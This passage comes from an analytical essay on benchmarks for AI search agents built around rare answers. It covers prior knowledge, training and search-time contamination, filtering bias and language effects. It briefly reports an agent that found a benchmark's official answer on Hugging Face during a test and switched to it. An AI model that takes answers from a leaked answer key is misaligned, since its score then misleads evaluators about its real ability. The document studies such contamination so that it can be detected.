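| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
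| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

Every model did worse when it searched a library that lacked the evidence than when it could not search at all. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes this to models guessing an answer from memory and searching mainly to confirm it. As support, it reports that more than half of the models' searches used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because people also test hunches when they search.

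The instructions may explain part of the fall. The closed-book prompt required a guess, while the default search prompt told models to "avoid unsupported speculation" and to answer once they had enough information. A model that followed the search prompt would drop a correct guess if it found no support for it. The library also still contained documents that looked relevant but were not. A search with the evidence removed cannot replace a closed-book test, because it would have put MiniMax's prior knowledge at only 8%.

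With ordinary web search, eleven models scored 51.4–77.3% on BrowseComp and 28.0–43.2% on LiveBrowseComp. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but its published scores show a drop of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6. People did about equally well on both benchmarks, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones in similar amounts of time. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

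The human results suggest that LiveBrowseComp is not simply harder, so the models plausibly scored lower because they could not rely on memory as much. That is unlikely to be the only reason, because MiniMax's closed-book score was about twice the other models' and its score should then have fallen much further than theirs. It fell by 32.4 points, while GLM 5.1's fell by 34.1. New and obscure pages may also be harder to find through the single search service that all the models used.

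The rankings changed less than the scores. The rank correlation was 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. DeepSeek V3.2 moved furthest, from last of the eleven models to sixth. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.92 for the second pair. GLM 5.1 dropped from fourth to seventh, but GPT-5.4, Seed 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the top three places on both benchmarks.

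The number of searches per question is another sign of prior knowledge. On BrowseComp, models finished a large group of questions after very few steps, as they would if they already suspected the answer. On LiveBrowseComp, this group mostly disappeared.

### Measuring search apart from memory

When some answers are already known, it is tempting to subtract the closed-book score from the score with search and treat the rest as search skill. Suppose a model knows 25% of the answers. With search, it solves 90% of the questions it knows and 50% of those it does not. Its score is

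$$0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.50 = 0.60$$

Subtracting the closed-book score gives 35%, although the model's true success rate on unknown questions is 50%. The result is too low mainly because subtraction removes the known questions from the score but still divides by all the questions. Subtraction also removes all 25 points of prior knowledge, although the model earned only 22.5 points from those questions.

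The same arithmetic affects the gains that *LiveBrowseComp* reports when models use tools on BrowseComp. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 49.4 points and MiniMax M2.5 gained 28.5, which makes DeepSeek look far better at searching. The table estimates each model's success rate on the questions it could not answer without tools, under two assumptions about the questions it could answer without them.

| Model | Gain from tools | Rate on unknown questions if it solves all known ones | Rate if it solves 90% of known ones |
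|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.4 points | 62% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.5 points | 51% | 59% |

The gap shrinks from 21 points to 11 or fewer. It might have shrunk further if DeepSeek had reasoned in its closed-book test, because some of its apparent gain probably comes from knowledge that the test missed.

A builder who has the individual results does not need these assumptions. They can mark each question that a model answered without tools and report the model's search accuracy on the rest. Each model is then scored on a different set of questions, and a model that knows more may be left with harder ones. To compare two models fairly, the builder should also report their scores on the questions that neither answered without tools.

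### Isolating the effect of rarity

LiveBrowseComp cannot isolate the effect of obscurity because its questions are also recent. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses software to generate 800 English and Chinese questions from the live web. It has the same limitation because it combines fresh information with a popularity filter.

To separate the effect of rarity from that of recency, a benchmark builder could write questions about four groups of facts: old and well known, old and obscure, recent and well known, and recent and obscure. Comparing the two old groups would show the effect of rarity. The groups need to be fairly large, because with 100 questions in each, a difference between 20% and 10% accuracy is only about two standard errors, barely enough to rule out chance.

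A design that takes less work is to use only older facts and compare accuracy across popularity bands. Giordano and Razniewski tested 600 Wikidata entities, 200 in each of three bands, and measured an entity's popularity by its number of Wikidata statements. GPT-5.4's statements about the entities covered 24.2% of the reference facts in the least popular band, 28.5% in the middle band and 38.7% in the most popular one. DeepSeek V3.2 showed a similar pattern. Llama 4 Scout covered only 6–8% in every band, which leaves too little variation to show an effect. These results suggest that choosing less popular entities reduces prior knowledge but leaves a good deal of it, at least for entities in Wikidata.

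A weakness of popularity bands is that questions about obscure entities may be harder for other reasons. A writer might ask who designed a famous building but ask when an obscure one opened. *COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by asking the same question about a common and a rare entity of the same type. "Who designed this building?" could refer to the Sydney Opera House in one version and the Varsey lighthouse in the other.

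Researchers took entities from DBpedia, measured how common each was by its number of recorded relationships, and had GPT-4o mini write 283,455 shared questions with four answer options. In a sample of 200 pairs, experts judged that 95.5% of the questions had exactly one correct answer for each entity. All 16 models they tested did worse on questions about the rare entities.

They also ran a stricter second round to catch guesses. If a model was right but unsure, or wrong but confident, it had to judge each of the four options separately as true or false. It received credit only if all four judgements were correct.

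| Model | Common, first round | Rare, first round | Common, after second round | Rare, after second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.8% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.6% | 61.0% | 65.1% | 43.7% |

Llama 3 8B's gap in the first round is 14.6 points, or 19.4 points after correcting for random guessing. The much wider gaps after the second round are harder to interpret, because models were less sure about rare entities, so more of their correct answers about these entities probably faced the stricter test. The models are also old, so the design is now more useful than the percentages.

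The two versions in each pair have different correct answers and wrong options, so one set may be easier to guess. One faulty question asked where the Sydney O-Class Tram operated and included "Sydney, Australia" as an option. Among the valid questions in the expert sample, 9.4% had shortcuts of this kind. The study also varied the rarity of the subject, not the answer. To test rare answers directly, a benchmark builder could keep the question type the same and choose pairs that differ in how many documents mention both the subject and the answer.

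### What a failed answer leaves open

Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored, so a wrong answer in a closed-book test does not prove that the fact was absent from the training data. A search can prompt recall, since a model that cannot name Ekdahl unaided may recognise his name in a list of Nordic architects and look him up before the others.

The builder can check whether a model already knows the answers by turning each question into a choice between the right answer and three similar ones, such as four architects from the same country and period. Random guessing would score about 25%. With 300 questions, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a score above about 29% suggests that the model recognises some of the answers, provided the wrong options are equally plausible. The high scores that Zong and colleagues report on rare entities show how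 much easier it can be to pick an answer than to produce one.

Keeping some questions private helps show whether a model's correct answers come from prior knowledge or from leaked questions, because only the public questions can leak from the published file. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on its public and private questions in October 2026, the scores correlated at 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. This is good evidence that the public questions had not yet given models much of an advantage.

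### Discarding questions that models know

After the test, the builder can delete the questions whose answers the models already know. This makes the benchmark harder, especially for the models used to filter it.

Zong and colleagues' harder subset shows how large the effect can be. They kept questions about rare entities that at least three of six open models had answered wrongly, and removed those on which the models were most certain. On the full set of rare-entity questions, GPT-4o scored 86.5% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 69.1%, a gap of about 17 points. On the filtered subset, the same models scored 70.0% and 27.1%, a gap of 43 points. All the open models compared fell to between 22% and 32%, close to random guessing.

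The same bias affects tests of search. Suppose models A and B each know 60 answers in a set of 300, and 30 of those are the same. Both solve 90% of known questions and 50% of unknown ones when they search, so they are equally good. The builder deletes the 60 questions that A knows. A now knows none of the remaining 240 and scores 50%, but B still knows 30 and scores

$$\frac{30 \times 0.90 + 210 \times 0.50}{240} = 0.55$$

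B appears to be five points better only because the builder used A as the filter. Deleting the questions that either model can answer from memory would make their scores equal, but a third model would then have the same unfair advantage.

Filtering with models from several developers spreads the bias more evenly. The builder should publish the names and settings of those models, keep the deleted questions, and repeat the closed-book test on every new model before comparing its search score with those of older models.

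## How a benchmark of rare answers still becomes contaminated

A closed-book test shows only what models know when they take it. Suppose no current model can answer the 62 architecture questions, so the builder publishes them. Other people copy the file, print a few questions in papers and discuss them on forums. A year later, 40 web pages connect Tomas Ekdahl with the Varsey lighthouse, up from six. A new model may learn the answer from those pages or find one of them during the test. It could also answer correctly because it trained on text about obscure architects or can work out his name from the clues.

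### Copies of the published questions

Publishing the benchmark does not make Ekdahl popular. People download the whole question set without looking him up, so his search interest and page views stay close to zero, and a builder who rechecks only those signals will miss the contamination. But the number of documents that mention both Ekdahl and the lighthouse rises, so the builder should repeat that count in newer corpora and search those corpora for phrases from the questions.

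Even benchmarks designed to resist contamination end up online. Anyone can download *LiveBrowseComp* and *EvoBrowseComp* from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The LiveBrowseComp paper also prints several questions with their answers, including the one about WorkTime.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how much such copies raise scores. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training text of small models, repeating some questions more often than others. Each model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. (The paper gives the third level of exposure as 32 in some places and 36 in others.)

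| Parameters | Never seen | 4 exposures | 12 exposures | 32 exposures | 144 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four exposures raised the smallest model's score by about 6 points and the largest model's by about 16. But the effect fades if training continues on new text. When the smallest model trained on 15 times the standard amount of text, 12 exposures made no measurable difference. In another run, Bordt and colleagues put all the leaked questions into one early stretch of training. After training on five times the standard amount of further text, the model no longer scored higher even on questions it had seen 144 times.

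They found similar forgetting in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Four exposures raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, and 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, which also forgot minor contamination almost completely.

This is only partly reassuring for a benchmark that stays online. The exposures stopped in these forgetting experiments, but copies of a public benchmark can turn up throughout a corpus. Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered questions best when the exposures were spread evenly over training. If a copy appears in the last stage of training, little text follows to make the model forget it. The largest models may also forget less. A model with a trillion parameters and 22 trillion training tokens has only 22 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio in the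 table.

The size of the corpus also affects memorization. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted benchmark questions, biographies and book passages into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Some of the questions came from PopQA, the closest of these benchmarks to one with rare answers. Models memorized a text less well when the same number of copies was in the larger corpus, and they could forget text that did not appear again.

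Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, reached the more worrying conclusion that even one occurrence in the training data matters. They compared existing models' scores on whole benchmarks with their scores on the questions with no matching training text. This comparison cannot rule out that the matching questions were easier, or that a single exact match came with several reworded copies. The controlled experiments are better evidence about cause, although their models were much smaller than today's.

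#### Short answers and exact wording

In most of these experiments the model only had to pick the right option, which is easier than producing an answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied competition mathematics problems that require a written solution. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test. Up to about 10 copies made little difference, but scores jumped at around 100.

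Long solutions were harder to reproduce from memory. The largest model's training data contained 316 copies of each solution. Raising its sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes output more random, reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on those of around 400. An architect's name is only a few tokens long, so a model should be able to repeat it more reliably than a mathematical solution.

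When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the same numbers, the gain from contamination disappeared. A benchmark builder can therefore check for contamination by keeping a private rewording of each question. If a model does much better on the public wording than on the private one, it has probably seen the published file. Equal scores do not rule out a leak, because a model that has learned Ekdahl's name may give it for either wording.

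Leaked copies matter more when the answer is rare. If thousands of pages already state a famous fact, 34 more will hardly affect recall. For Ekdahl, the same 34 copies raise the number of documents from 6 to 40, roughly the range over which recall climbed in Lu and Zhang's small models. The real effect may be smaller because developers often remove duplicate pages before training.

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) describes a correction that developers can apply to their own models. They add some test questions to the training data, then use the results to estimate how much contamination has raised the score. An outside benchmark builder cannot do this, and the added questions can no longer be used as unseen test questions.

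### Finding the benchmark during the test

A model that has never trained on a benchmark can still find it online while taking the test, which is called search-time contamination. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI looked for it in the logs of three Perplexity search agents. They counted a question as contaminated if an agent retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face.

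| Benchmark | Questions contaminated |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% |
| GPQA | 1.9–4.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.0–1.2% |

In one log, an agent reached a wrong answer, then found the official one on Hugging Face and switched to it. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15%. If the drop was 15 percentage points, the leaked copies added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the risk depends on the search tool as well as the benchmark.

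Blocking one site also leaves copies available on other sites. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages published before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Later pages had therefore been helping, though some may have been legitimate sources. Perplexity's date filter relies on information that many pages lack, so it may have let some later copies through.

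Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished three levels of leakage in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. At the lowest level, the search results include an address that suggests a benchmark or exam site. At the middle level, a page contains the question or its specific context but not the answer. At the highest level, a page contains both the question and the answer. They tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent, on six medical benchmarks, including MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions that many websites have copied.

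| Highest level found | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 90.2% |
| Suspicious address | 44.7% | 84.4% |
| Question or its context | 5.5% | 61.7% |
| Question and answer | 24.3% | 94.9% |

Accuracy was higher only when the agent found the answer. But the groups may differ in difficulty, because an agent that struggles with a question searches longer and has more chances to find a copy. Changes in the agent's prediction on the same question are better evidence. On MedMCQA, the agent's current prediction was right 19% of the time just before the agent found a leaked answer and 79% of the time just after. The first figure is somewhat too low because Wang and colleagues counted missing predictions as wrong.

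Their headline estimate, that contamination can raise a score by up to 4%, should be treated with more caution. It matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and its score on those with no sign of leakage (20.8%). The agent found the answer to only three of the 149, which could have added at most 2 points. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from comparing different sets of questions.

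Frequent leakage does not always raise the score much, either. For 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark, Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing the question and its answer. It scored 97% without search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with search.

#### Checking the pages an agent opens

In a search test, a model that opens the local history of Varsey and reads Ekdahl's name there has done what the test requires. Contamination occurs when the model instead finds his name in a copy of the benchmark. A rule that flags every page containing the answer would wrongly count both cases as contamination.

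Rare answers may make this kind of leak more likely. The Varsey question combines a closed school, a new ferry and a herring cannery. Perhaps only a copy of the benchmark mentions all three, so a search engine may rank that copy first.

But rarity also makes leaks easier to detect, because the builder has a short list of legitimate sources. Only six documents connected Ekdahl with the lighthouse before publication. If a model gives his name without opening any of them, a person can read the log to see where it got the answer. This would be impractical for a famous architect with thousands of sources.

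The builder can also automatically remove any retrieved page that contains a long phrase from the question. This catches copies on sites the builder didn't block, though it misses translations and heavy rewordings. A stricter option is to give every agent the same fixed library of documents, as BrowseComp-Plus does. The library has to exclude benchmark copies but include enough irrelevant pages that finding the six relevant ones still takes some skill.

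Limiting an agent to reputable sources does not always prevent leakage. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers for the sample of 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark based on PubMed articles.

### Training on obscure entities

A developer can also add text about rare entities to the training data without seeing the benchmark. Databases such as Wikidata and Google Maps list millions of obscure places and people, and a language model can turn each entry into several paragraphs or questions. *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (CH-Wang, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that models without tools were weak on questions about places in its search benchmark, BLUR, and suggests generating several descriptions of every building on Google Maps as extra training data.

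Suppose a developer generates 50 passages about each architect in Wikidata. Ekdahl then appears in 56 documents in that developer's corpus, although people wrote only six of them. The passages also vary in wording, which can help models learn. His page views, search interest and count in public corpora do not change, so he still appears obscure by all the builder's measurements.

Training sets for search agents can overlap with benchmarks in a similar way. EvoBrowseComp disguises its clues with methods from earlier work, including DeepDive, a 2025 project that built search questions from knowledge graphs to train agents. If benchmark builders and agent developers both start from Wikidata, they may independently choose the same obscure facts. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell how often this happens.

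This kind of training gives a model prior knowledge rather than leaked questions, so it spoils a test of search but not a test of knowledge.

The best protection is to take some answers from sources that are hard to process in bulk, such as scanned local histories or printed registers. The builder can also use these answers to check for contamination, by comparing closed-book accuracy on answers with and without a Wikidata entry, matched by document count. If a new model improves much more on the answers with entries, its developer may have trained it on generated text about database entries.

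### Working out an answer from its clues

A model may be able to answer a question without having learned the fact in it if the clues leave only a few candidates. BLUR has 573 questions in which people describe something whose name they cannot remember, such as a film, a book or a building. The researchers encouraged question writers to choose obscure things but did not measure popularity. A second person then tried to identify each item from the description, and the researchers dropped any question on which the two people could not agree.

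| System | BLUR score |
|---|---|
| Search engine, first page of results | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without tools | 40% |
| OpenAI's o1 without tools | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an agent from Hugging Face | 56% |
| People | 98% |

The best system with tools scored only 7 points higher than the best model without them, but this gap understates how much the tools helped because the two results come from different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 16 points from the agent's tools. These models are well out of date, but the high scores without tools show how much models could already do from a description alone.

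CH-Wang and colleagues attribute these scores to models combining details they had learned separately. The exact descriptions were not online, but information about the items often was. One example describes a woman who loses her memory after a car accident and has to get to know her husband again. DeepSeek R1 recalled *The Vow*, a book based on a true story, and then worked out the character's name.

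The same approach could work on a question about a little-known lighthouse. Suppose a model can name 200 Nordic architects, and the clues about date and style rule out all but four. If the right one is among those four, the model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, even if it has never read who designed the lighthouse.

A rare answer helps because the model must produce the name before it can check it against the clues. If the answer is an architect named Ekdahl and he is not among the 200 architects the model can list, it can't reach him by eliminating the others. This protection is weak when an obscure answer belongs to a short, well-documented list, such as the villages on one island. Benchmark builders should therefore check how many candidates the clues leave, as well as how famous the answer is.

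### The dispute over BrowseComp

It can be hard to tell whether models score well on BrowseComp because its answers leaked or because the models have broad prior knowledge. LiveBrowseComp attributes high scores without tools mainly to prior knowledge, and argues that a model could answer many of the questions even if none had leaked. EvoBrowseComp instead describes BrowseComp as compromised, citing a 2026 Anthropic report as confirmation that the benchmark's answers have appeared in public data. Models could therefore have trained on those answers, but the answers' appearance in public data doesn't show which models did.

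The earliest scores partly support the prior-knowledge explanation. OpenAI's original *BrowseComp* paper (2025) reports that o1 answered 9.9% of the questions without browsing, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4.5 and 0.6% for GPT-4o. These models were tested before the benchmark was public, so they cannot have learned the answers from published copies of it. Question writers also had to check that GPT-4o and o1 failed on their questions, which probably lowered both models' scores.

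The 2026 scores of 20.4–44.5% are much higher, but those models had four attempts at each question. If o1 had a 9.9% chance on every question, its expected score over four independent attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.099)^4 \approx 34\%$$

Its true score would have been lower, because a model tends to get the same questions right or wrong on each attempt. Even so, part of the apparent rise comes from the extra attempts. The same calculation gives at most 3.6% for GPT-4.5, which did not reason before answering. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 20.4% with reasoning off, so some of the improvement is probably real. But it was prompted to work through each clue and guess, which may account for some of the difference.

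The models' sizes don't fit the prior-knowledge explanation well. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% with 230 billion parameters, the fewest of any model whose size is known. The Kimi models have a trillion parameters and scored 19 and 25 points lower on BrowseComp-Plus. In Li's tests of obscure facts, a fourfold increase in size raised accuracy by about 10 points on average. That figure is only a rough guide because BrowseComp has different questions, but the Kimi models should still have had an advantage.

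The test settings don't clearly explain MiniMax's lead. The Kimi and GLM models could reason at length, while MiniMax answered in a single call with an 8,192-token limit, which does not look like an advantage.

Either a leak into MiniMax's training data or training on synthetic questions about similar facts would explain the result. MiniMax also did well without tools on BrowseComp's Chinese counterpart, which could be due to broad knowledge or to leaks from both benchmarks. Most likely, prior knowledge and inference explain much of what all the models can answer, while something else explains MiniMax's extra 20 points or so. There is not enough evidence to say whether a leak caused that difference.

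The scores below 2% on LiveBrowseComp cannot settle the dispute. Its questions were unpublished at the time of testing and ask about recent facts, so both explanations predict low scores. A better test would use new, private questions about facts as old and obscure as those in BrowseComp. If MiniMax kept its lead on those questions, broad knowledge would be the better explanation. If the lead disappeared, a leak or training on BrowseComp's particular facts would be more likely.

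### Using fresh facts

EvoBrowseComp shows the benefits and limits of building questions from fresh facts. Its software, built on DeepSeek V3.2, collected about 50,000 starting points by searching for people, products and events that appeared or changed in 2026. It then gathered facts from the web, combined them into a question and checked for shortcuts or unnecessary steps. The final answer had to depend on information from 2026, but some clues could be older.

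Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model tested, answered 46.2% of the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. On the Chinese questions, it scored 38.3% with tools and 14.0% without. Four Qwen 3.5 models, from 27 billion to 397 billion parameters, all scored below 3% in English without tools, with no clear improvement at larger sizes. One would expect this if the facts were too recent for any of them to have learned.

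The scores with tools are less informative about search skill, because each model could make only 40 tool calls. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 27.2% with reasoning off and 16.5% at its highest reasoning effort, where it went over the limit on 75.5% of the questions.

DeepSeek V3.2 had the second-highest score without tools in both languages, at 6.3% and 10.3%, well ahead of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V3.2 also generated the questions, so it may be better at guessing the answers it tends to choose. Builders who use a model to generate questions should leave it out of the main comparison, or at least report its result separately.

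EvoBrowseComp does not require its fresh answers to be rare. Its starting points came from widely covered news and official websites, and its popularity filter removed only older facts. Many of the answers may therefore be common in the pretraining data of models trained in 2027. Choosing obscure facts from the start would delay this contamination. Next year, a botanist's newly discovered notebook may still be mentioned on only three websites, while thousands of pages may discuss a new head of government.

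### Replacing and withholding questions

The EvoBrowseComp team plans to replace contaminated questions every year. It will test the best models on each question without tools and remove the questions that most of them answer correctly. A question that only one or two models can answer from memory can remain, giving those models an advantage.

Regeneration also takes a lot of computing. The 800 questions required about 40,000 hours of processor time (50 hours each), 57,000 searches and 64,000 page visits. People checked 400 of the questions, and 87.8% passed every test of accuracy and clarity. At that rate, nearly 100 of the 800 questions would have at least one fault, so people still need to review what the software produces.

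Builders of rare-answer benchmarks have many possible replacements for a retired question, since there are far more obscure architects than famous ones. Matching document counts also helps keep editions comparable. If a retired question had six relevant documents, its replacement should have about six as well. Otherwise, a lower score on the new edition might only mean that its answers are harder to find.

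Keeping questions private helps keep copies of them out of training data and search results. BLUR has 100 questions with public answers, 250 whose answers are withheld and 223 that are entirely private. Withholding only the answers gives weaker protection, because anyone who solves a question can post the result, and one person found Ekdahl's name in 50 minutes. A private set can leak too, for example if a company keeps the prompts that testers send to its model and later trains on them.

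Even if a question is kept private, a model may be able to answer it from ordinary text it has already learned. A private question about the Eiffel Tower's designer would still be useless for testing search. Rare answers make this less likely, and privacy keeps the benchmark from becoming one of the main sources of the rare fact. The two work best together if the builder publishes a small sample to show what the questions are like and keeps the rest on a server that runs the tests.

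## What choosing rare answers does to the meaning of a score

Suppose a search agent scores 30% on a private test about obscure architects. It had memorized none of the answers, so its score came from searching, but the reason it missed the other 70% is still unclear. Its search tool may not have indexed the right pages, or some of the reference answers may be wrong. Another agent that scores 40% may have done better because it trained on more Swedish text. These problems become more likely as the answers get rarer.

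### Pages that a search tool cannot find

An entity that few people write about is hard to look up as well as hard to remember. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) uses this to explain why its simplest questions were not always the easiest. Its software compares two copies of Wikidata made three months apart and writes questions about facts that editors added or changed in between. Level 1 questions ask about a single fact, such as which country will host a conference. Level 2 questions give several clues to one entity, and level 3 questions make a clue vaguer and add a step. As expected, level 1 was the easiest for facts from late 2021. But for facts from mid-2025, the published averages for two larger Qwen models were 18.8% on level 1 and 21.0% on level 2.

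The paper calls this a "rare-entity effect". Single-fact questions are more often about new or obscure entities, which search indexes cover poorly, while the extra clues in level 2 questions make the right page easier to find.

The evidence for this is weak. The researchers did not measure how rare each entity was. With only 150 level 1 questions and 100 level 2 questions, chance could easily produce a gap of 2 points. The published averages also don't match the twelve individual results listed with them, which average 18.4% on level 1 and 17.4% on level 2. The reversal does appear for Search-R1, a method that trains a model to run its own searches, with averages of about 28% on level 1 and 33% on level 2. But plain retrieval, which gives the model up to three passages, averaged 35% on level 1 and 23.5% on level 2. If the index had lacked the right pages, plain retrieval should have scored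 lower too.

Even so, no agent can read a page that its search tool never returns. If an agent has no prior knowledge, its score is roughly

$$\text{score} = c \times s$$

where $c$ is the share of questions whose source pages the tool can return, and $s$ is the share of those questions that the agent answers correctly. An agent with $c = 0.60$ and $s = 0.50$ scores 30%. Another with $c = 0.90$ and $s = 0.40$ scores 36%, although it does less with the pages it can reach.

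A rare answer has only a handful of source pages, so the benchmark builder can measure $c$ directly by searching for the subject and answer together in each tool and checking whether any of those pages appear. The fairest comparison uses only the questions for which every tool returns a source page. People solved about as many questions on LiveBrowseComp as on BrowseComp, so LiveBrowseComp's obscure pages were probably not much harder for a person to find.

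### Sources that are wrong or disagree

When a fact has few sources, the answer key depends heavily on each of them. If 5% of sources get a type of fact wrong, a 500-question benchmark that relies on one source per question will have about 25 wrong reference answers. Requiring two independent sources to agree would leave one or two at most. Errors in the key also lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores. With 5% of the key wrong, a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly loses 4.5 points, while one that answers 30% correctly loses 1.5.

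Sources can also disagree without either being clearly wrong. ElephantBench, the benchmark in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, consists of such cases. Its builders started with web documents that a standard quality filter would discard and had a language model find pairs that gave incompatible accounts of the same fact. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 of these pairs. A web agent then looked for independent support for both accounts, and people reviewed the evidence, which left 1,094 questions. One is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which websites give as either 26 or 27 August 1910.

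Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for about 45%. If the answer key had listed one account at random, the model could have lost about 23 points for answers that independent sources support.

The actual loss would depend on which account the answer key followed. Models recalled both accounts more often when more documents supported the less common one, so a model that gives a single answer will probably give the version most websites repeat. A benchmark builder who takes the answer from a careful local history could mark that model wrong, while one who copies the popular version could reward it for repeating a mistake.

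ElephantBench does not show how often sources disagree about rare facts, because its builders selected disagreements. Its facts are also better known than one might expect from the discarded documents. The strongest models gave no correct account, or added a wrong one, for only 2–3% of the questions. A model with 2 billion parameters did so for 81%, so the answers weren't easy to guess.

A benchmark builder can accept every well-supported answer or drop the disputed questions. Checking a database automatically is not enough to show that a question has only one answer. LiveSearchBench keeps a question only if a Wikidata query returns exactly one answer, but the query would also return one answer if a second existed and nobody had entered it. Such gaps are more likely for obscure entities, because fewer people maintain their records.

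### Obscure in which language?

Tobias Meister is the usual German voice of Brad Pitt. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) checked 12 language editions of Wikipedia for *ECLeKTic* and found an article about him only in German. A benchmark builder who checked only English page views might think he is obscure, although he is well known on German websites.

The researchers had Gemini write questions from articles like this one, and people checked them. Of the 384 that remained, 90% came from articles with no English version. Two published scores imply that Gemini 2.0 Pro, now an old model, could still answer about 64% of the questions in the article's own language. When asked in other languages, it could give only about 65% of those answers. A closed-book test in English alone would therefore miss some of a model's prior knowledge.

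Popularity also varies between languages. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of gaps in Wikidata, cites a study that used Wikipedia page views to compare English and non-English entities. The study found notable differences among entities of medium and low popularity, which are the ones a rare-answer benchmark uses.

Adding up page views across languages helps, but it favours large languages. A singer whom everyone in Iceland knows may have fewer total views than a minor American actor. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) instead started from the 6,000 most visited pages in each of 31 languages and removed topics that annotators judged to be known worldwide. The questions are therefore about things that are popular locally but often obscure elsewhere. The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4%, with a gap of almost 35 points between its best and worst languages.

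The better ranking depends on a model's training data. An ordinary web crawl may contain little text about the Icelandic singer, but a developer who has collected Icelandic books and newspapers will have much more. The safest rule is to calculate an entity's percentile in each language edition and apply the popularity limit to the highest one.

A filter based only on English could give an advantage to models trained on other languages. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, asked 30 open models the same 3,300 multiple-choice quiz questions in six languages. LLaMmlein, a small model trained on German, scored 46% in German but 36–39% in French, Italian, Spanish and Dutch. A model's country of origin may also matter. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, found that Chinese models generally did better than American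 ones on questions about Chinese history, literature and poetry.

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei et al., 2026) compared English with 13 local languages on about 80 models. A model may score lower in Arabic because its Arabic is poor, even if it recalls facts about Arab culture more easily in that language. To separate the two effects, the researchers measured the gap between Arabic and English on questions about local culture, then subtracted the gap on questions that need no local knowledge. After this correction, the local language had an advantage in 98% of model-language pairs.

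The advantage was larger for models built in the region, by 0.70 in log-odds for Chinese, 0.60 for Arabic and 0.30 for French. An increase of 0.70 would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 67%. This measure compares languages within the same model, so it does not directly show that Chinese models know more about China.

Region is only a rough guide to what a model knows. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that older models often knew more about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, despite doing poorly in Chinese and Hindi. The effect on rankings is also uncertain. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared local questions with ones translated from English and found that some scores differed by up to 22 points, but the ranking of the models did not change. Qwen was the only Chinese model family they tested, so their result is weak evidence about regional advantages.

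A benchmark builder can limit the problem by drawing answers from several regions and running the closed-book test in each answer's main language as well as in English. Publishing scores by region would show whether, for example, a Chinese model leads only on Chinese answers.

### When the question supplies the evidence

Rarity made little difference in one medical benchmark. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,407 recent case reports into series of multiple-choice questions that follow a patient from first symptoms to long-term treatment. A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question correctly. Physicians labelled 1,181 of the cases as rare and 226 as more common.

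| Model | Rare cases | More common cases |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 36.0% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 | 35.7% | 35.1% |
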